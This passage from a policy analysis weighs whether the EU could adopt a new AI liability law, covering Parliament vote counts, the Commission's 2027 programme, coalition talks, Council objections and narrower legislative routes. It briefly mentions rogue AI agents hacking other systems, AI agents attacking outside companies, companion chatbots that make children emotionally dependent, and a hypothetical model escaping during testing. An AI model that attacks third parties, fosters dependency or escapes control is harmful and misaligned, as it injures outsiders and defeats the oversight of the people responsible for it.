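Industry has a better argument about useful products that sometimes fail. An AI system might miss fewer tumours than a radiologist does, but if its developer must pay for every miss while the hospital pays only when a radiologist is negligent, the safer method could cost more. Some developers might then leave the market. This is plausible because Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits can reduce the supply of some kinds of medical device, even while making others safer. Bertolini would answer that insurance can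 spread the cost among everyone who benefits. That works only if hospitals are willing to pay the higher price, so lawmakers would be wise to look at medical AI separately before imposing strict liability for all high-risk systems.

### Applying the AI Act first

The most cautious position is for the EU to see how well the AI Act works before adding another law. Preventing an injury is better than compensating someone for it, and regulators have only just begun to use their new powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

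Bertolini's study gives this position some unexpected support. He believes safety laws influence companies' spending on safety, but found no evidence that product liability does. He also wants the EU to monitor whether the new Product Liability Directive reduces costs and uncertainty. Someone who cares only about preventing accidents could conclude from his study that enforcing the AI Act deserves more attention than a new liability law.

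But Bertolini wants liability law mainly for compensation, which the Act will not provide however well regulators enforce it. A liability law also wouldn't take much away from enforcement, because judges would apply it rather than the AI Office. Uuk told Jahangir that van Sparrentak, Benifei, Voss and other MEPs had pointed to gaps in the law that leave people and European businesses not fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments. Better enforcement could make such experiments rarer, but any harm they caused would still have to be compensated.

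Waiting could also mean that victims would not benefit from a new law until late 2034. The last of the postponed high-risk duties will apply only from August 2028, so if the Commission wanted two years of experience with all of them, it could not propose a law before the second half of 2030. Negotiations and national implementation might then take two years each. The delay is harder to accept because current law gives many people with purely financial losses no reasonable alternative.

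The EU's own advisers have not settled whether new liability rules would do more good than harm. On 16 November 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published a joint statement for the Commission. The abstract of Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* calls for effective enforcement of the AI Act, stronger testing of highly autonomous systems, independent evaluation and incident reporting, but does not mention liability. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists the statement's four recommendations, none of which concerns compensation.

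The advisers were writing about how to control AI's risks, not advising against a liability law, and they said that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. Their call to learn from failures and near misses could also help answer the liability question. If the Commission decides to wait, it could ask courts to record claims that involve AI, and ask lawyers and consumer organisations how many people they turn away because the evidence would cost too much. Insurers could report what they charge and which claims they refuse to cover. By 2030 the Commission would have evidence about actual victims and companies, which it largely lacked in 2022.

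## Could a new AI liability law pass?

A broad AI liability law is unlikely to pass before the next European elections in 2029. Parliament can formally ask the Commission to propose one, but that takes 361 votes, and the groups that want new rules cannot reach that without many members of the EPP. The Commission can also refuse. Coverage of the October debate mentions no government that has dropped its objections to the old directive. A small change to another law is more likely to pass, although most of the ideas now under discussion would prevent harm rather than compensate for it.

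### How Parliament can ask for a law

Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can ask the Commission to propose legislation if a majority of all its members votes for the request. At least 361 of the 720 members must therefore vote in favour, however many turn up, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The legal affairs committee would probably draft the request, but it would first need permission from the leaders of the political groups. If the leaders cannot agree, they vote, and each leader's vote is weighted by the size of their group.

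If the Commission decides not to propose a law, it must give its reasons, but Parliament cannot overrule it. Von der Leyen promised in 2019 to answer Parliament's requests under Article 225 with a legislative act. That would make a flat refusal awkward for her, but it wouldn't oblige her to propose what Parliament wants. Voss's 2020 resolution was one such request, and 23 months later the Commission responded by proposing a directive that left out the strict liability Parliament had asked for.

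If Parliament adopted a request in autumn 2027 and the Commission again took 23 months, the proposal would not arrive until after the 2029 elections, in the last months of this Commission's term. National governments can also request a proposal under Article 241, and only 14 of the 27 need to agree, but the Commission can refuse them too.

### The Commission's plans for 2027

The opening of the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the year's shocks, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires. The AI plans in its chapter on competitiveness include a blueprint for industrial AI in five sectors, among them health and defence, and support for chips, data and computing power, but no liability law. A proposal could still appear under another heading, and the Commission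 can add one during the year.

The Commission's plans for 2027 are discouraging for supporters of a liability law. It promises a limited number of new initiatives and wants Parliament and the Council to finish the bills they already have. It is also dropping proposals that are unlikely to pass, including an energy tax reform stuck since 2021, according to Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026). Bonini's *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (2026) puts the number of withdrawn proposals at 18. The Commission will therefore probably want to see some support for an AI liability law before it proposes one again.

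The programme also includes a planned "Pact against gold-plating", under which governments would have to be open about any national rules they add when they implement EU law. The old AI Liability Directive expressly let them add stricter rules that benefit victims, so a new directive on the same model would fit badly with the Commission's agenda. A regulation would fit better, but governments protective of their private law would find it harder to accept.

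The programme for 2026 had no AI liability initiative either, as the law firm MAAK noted. The Commission's only remaining commitment is its February 2025 promise to assess whether to make another proposal. On 10 November 2026 Renew Europe was still suggesting that this assessment examine how easily families can seek redress when a child suffers harm. Neither Síkela nor Virkkunen committed the Commission to a proposal in their reported remarks in October.

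### Counting votes in Parliament

The table shows what different groups could achieve if every member attended and followed the group line. The seat counts for the Patriots (85) and the ECR (84) are Sieps figures from July 2026.

| Groups | Seats | Compared with 361 | Position on AI liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&D, Greens, Left | 233 | 128 short | S&D and the Greens want new rules; the Left backed the old directive |
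| S&D, Greens, Left, Renew | 311 | 50 short | Renew opposed the old directive |
| EPP, S&D, Greens | 373 | 12 over | Possible only if the EPP changes its mind |
| EPP, S&D, Renew | 398 | 37 over | Possible only if the EPP and Renew both change their minds |
| EPP, Patriots, ECR | 354 | 7 short | Leading voices in all three opposed the old directive |
| EPP and all three groups to its right | 382 | 21 over | Could reject a liability law without help |

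A request under Article 225 is easier to stop than it looks from these totals, because opponents only have to keep the votes in favour below 361 and don't need a majority of their own. The EPP and the ECR, which together have 269 seats, could do this if another 91 members voted against, abstained or were absent.

Other groups have sometimes beaten the EPP. In January 2026 Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to refer the EU's trade agreement with the Mercosur countries of South America to the Court of Justice. CEPS describes the winning side as a "horseshoe majority" that included the far left, the Greens and the far right. Supporters of AI liability would struggle to assemble the same coalition, since the Patriots and the ECR wanted to reject the old directive. Parliament's decision to sue over the patents bill also passed with 334 votes, but that total would not have been enough for a request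 under Article 225.

Supporters would need fewer votes if the Commission made a proposal without waiting for a formal request, because Parliament can adopt its first-reading position by a majority of the votes cast. In the patents vote, 628 members voted for or against, so 315 votes would have been enough. With the same attendance, S&D, the Greens, the Left and Renew would cast about 276 votes and need roughly 40 more.

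Even the political centre finds it difficult to reach 361 votes. In September the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola of the EPP, said that finding 361 votes for the EU's next long-term budget would be the biggest challenge ahead, according to Euractiv's *Remaniement de mi-mandat*. The November resolution on AI and democracy received 405 votes, but compensation divides the groups much more than international cooperation does.

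### What EPP dissenters could change

If all of Renew joined the left-wing groups, supporters would need 50 of the EPP's 185 members, or 27%. If only half of Renew joined, supporters would need 89, almost half of the EPP. Voss's party, the CDU, and its Bavarian sister party won 29 seats in 2024. Even if he persuaded all 29 members and all of Renew voted in favour, the request would still fail by 21 votes. He also could not count on all 29, because Andreas Schwab, a CDU member, supported the withdrawal in 2025.

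Voss can help more before a vote than during one. He knows the subject better than almost anyone in Parliament and has already worked with Benifei on a revised proposal. But his arguments for harmonised liability have not changed the EPP's position since January 2025. Support from Schwab, whose two-year wait ends in February 2027, would be a better sign that the group is changing its position, because members who share his caution are more likely to follow him than to follow Voss.

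The EPP also has little need to compromise on a liability law, which would add obligations for business, because it has the votes to remove such obligations. Nicolai von Ondarza, an expert on EU institutions at the German research institute SWP, told the German broadcaster DW that the group increasingly chooses between two majorities, one with the Socialists and Liberals and one with the parties to its right. It used this freedom in December 2025, when Parliament voted 428 to 218 to simplify companies' sustainability reporting. Sieps includes that vote among its examples of the EPP turning right or using other majorities.

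### Where Renew stands

Renew's seminar on 10 November was about children who turn to AI chatbots for companionship. The main speaker was Megan Garcia, an American lawyer whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She believes his conversations with Character.AI chatbots contributed to his death. Researchers from Trinity College Dublin also presented a study of AI companions.

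Michael McNamara said that a parent may be able to see what a chatbot told a child but will find it much harder to learn how the company designed the chatbot to respond to a lonely or distressed child. He wanted the people who make those design choices to explain how they tested for the risks. The old directive's disclosure rules addressed a similar problem, though probably not for companion chatbots. In his published remarks, McNamara did not ask for parents to have a right to the company's records in court.

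The seminar concentrated on the proposed EU KIDS Act instead. The act would require companies to keep children away from chatbot features that imitate personal relationships in ways likely to make the children emotionally dependent. This safety rule could also help victims without any new liability law. If breaching it triggered the Product Liability Directive's presumption of defect, the family of a child who became ill could rely on the breach in a claim.

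A day later, other Renew members sounded different. Renew Europe's *Beating AI defeatism* (2026) describes their visit to JUPITER, a German supercomputer, where João Cotrim de Figueiredo of Portugal called for EU laws to be simplified further. "We cannot regulate our way up the AI ladder," he said. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, wanted to amend data protection law because researchers had complained about red tape. Neither was talking about liability, but both seem unlikely to lead a campaign for a new liability law.

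Renew's divisions also affect its choice of partners. EUmatrix's *European Parliament*, an outlook on the mid-term reshuffle of Parliament's top posts, describes Dutch and other northern liberals as more open to working with the right, though they are a minority in the group. Renew would most likely support a narrow rule on children and chatbots but split over a general law. The number of EPP members that supporters need would then be much closer to 89 than to 50.

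### The suspended coalition talks

Relations between the centrist groups broke down in November. The EPP, S&D and Renew had been negotiating for about two weeks on an agreement for the second half of Parliament's term. It was to cover the division of senior posts and a joint effort to re-elect Metsola (Euronews, *Socialists and Liberals suspend coalition talks*, 2026). S&D and Renew wanted the EPP to promise not to rely on far-right votes. On 24 November Manfred Weber, the EPP's leader, rejected any commitment to work only with those two groups.

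The next day the EPP voted with the Patriots and the ECR for an amendment to a package of environmental laws, calling for a review of the EU's directives on habitats and birds. S&D and Renew immediately suspended the talks, according to *EPP’s alliance with far-right groups deepens divisions in European Parliament* (Oren, 2026). Oren attributes the suspension to the environmental vote and the wider dispute over far-right support. AI liability was not the cause, and Oren does not mention AI.

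The groups were soon negotiating again. Politico obtained a draft agreement from late November, which il Giornale's *Accordo per salvare l'alleanza Ue* (2026) described on 4 December. Under the draft, the responsible commissioner would meet members of the three groups before publishing a legislative proposal or a sensitive policy paper. According to Laranjeira's *Centrão europeu procura travar aproximação à extrema-direita* (2026), one or two members from each group would attend and could point out their red lines. The draft did not require the EPP to work only with S&D and Renew. The groups still disagreed about whether they must respect committee deals in plenary.

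They had to agree in principle by 8 December, when Parliament's group leaders were due to hold their last meeting of the year. On 7 December, Euronews' *Metsola's third-term bid faces centrist tensions* (2026) reported that divisions among the centrist groups could still complicate Metsola's re-election.

This dispute could help supporters of an AI liability law, because the three groups are also trying to agree on a legislative agenda for the next two years, and S&D could ask for a liability law in return for supporting Metsola. But S&D has limited bargaining power because no rival candidate has emerged, and it would have to use that power on AI rather than on keeping the far right out of EPP majorities. The dispute could also hurt supporters if it leads commissioners to consult the centrist groups before they publish anything, because the EPP could then object to a liability proposal before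 the public sees it. The Greens, whose member van Sparrentak made the most ambitious request in October, would not be part of those consultations.

### Would governments now accept a law?

France, Belgium, Czechia and Austria, the clearest critics of the old text in the Council, are too small to block a law by themselves. Germany has almost 19% of the EU's population, so the four could block a new proposal if Germany joined them. Germany could do so by abstaining, because an abstention in the Council does not count as support. Supporters therefore need either to get Germany to vote in favour or to win over France.

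The AI incidents of 2026 give governments a reason to reconsider their objections to a new liability law, but do not resolve all of them. France argued that national law was sufficient, and a French official could reasonably support that position by citing Hugging Face's possible claim under French law. The case for a new law would be much stronger if a victim could not find out which company's agent had attacked it.

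The Czech objection was about a lack of court cases. The incidents prove that AI agents can harm outsiders, which was harder to show in 2024, but they have not yet led to a European judgment in which a victim with a good claim lost for lack of proof. They may be more persuasive to the Dutch government, which had asked for workshops on concrete cases, because they provide several.

Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania all objected to the disclosure rules, but their objection has also weakened, because the Product Liability Directive already requires them to allow disclosure orders during a lawsuit. A new AI law that used the same procedure would require much less of these governments than the 2022 proposal did. It would not provide for disclosure before a lawsuit, but that concession may be worth making to win Italy's vote.

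### Narrower routes

The planned Digital Fairness Act is an obvious candidate for a narrower rule because it is a consumer law. The law firm Pinsent Masons expected the Commission to propose it in the last quarter of 2026, to deal with unfair and deceptive practices that existing law does not cover. The main proposals in *Digital Fairness Act*, a paper the Socialists and Democrats published in October, include bans on subscription traps and on paid loot boxes in video games, and limits on designs that keep people online. None of them concerns compensation for harm caused by AI, even though Agius Saliba, who asked for the liability directive in the same month, presented the paper.

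The act could still help some victims indirectly. EU law already requires governments to give consumers remedies, including compensation, when unfair commercial practices harm them. If the Commission added manipulative chatbots to the list of unfair practices, a user who lost money because of one might be able to use those remedies. Hugging Face could not, because it is a company, and a rejected job applicant would have trouble because she was not the employer's customer.

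Voss and Benifei preferred to put an updated liability directive into a digital simplification package. The Commission's plans for 2027 could accommodate this, since they include a broader digital package and more simplification of digital rules. The proposal would also let the EPP support liability rules without appearing to support more regulation. However, a package designed to reduce companies' obligations could attract amendments that weaken the liability rules too.

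A review of the Product Liability Directive would be slower. The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030, and an evaluation produces a report, not new rules. The Commission could propose an amendment sooner, for example to make developers liable for injuries caused by a model that escapes during testing. Such an amendment would be short and would use a strict liability system that governments have already accepted. But it would not help a company like Hugging Face unless lawmakers also let businesses claim under the directive.
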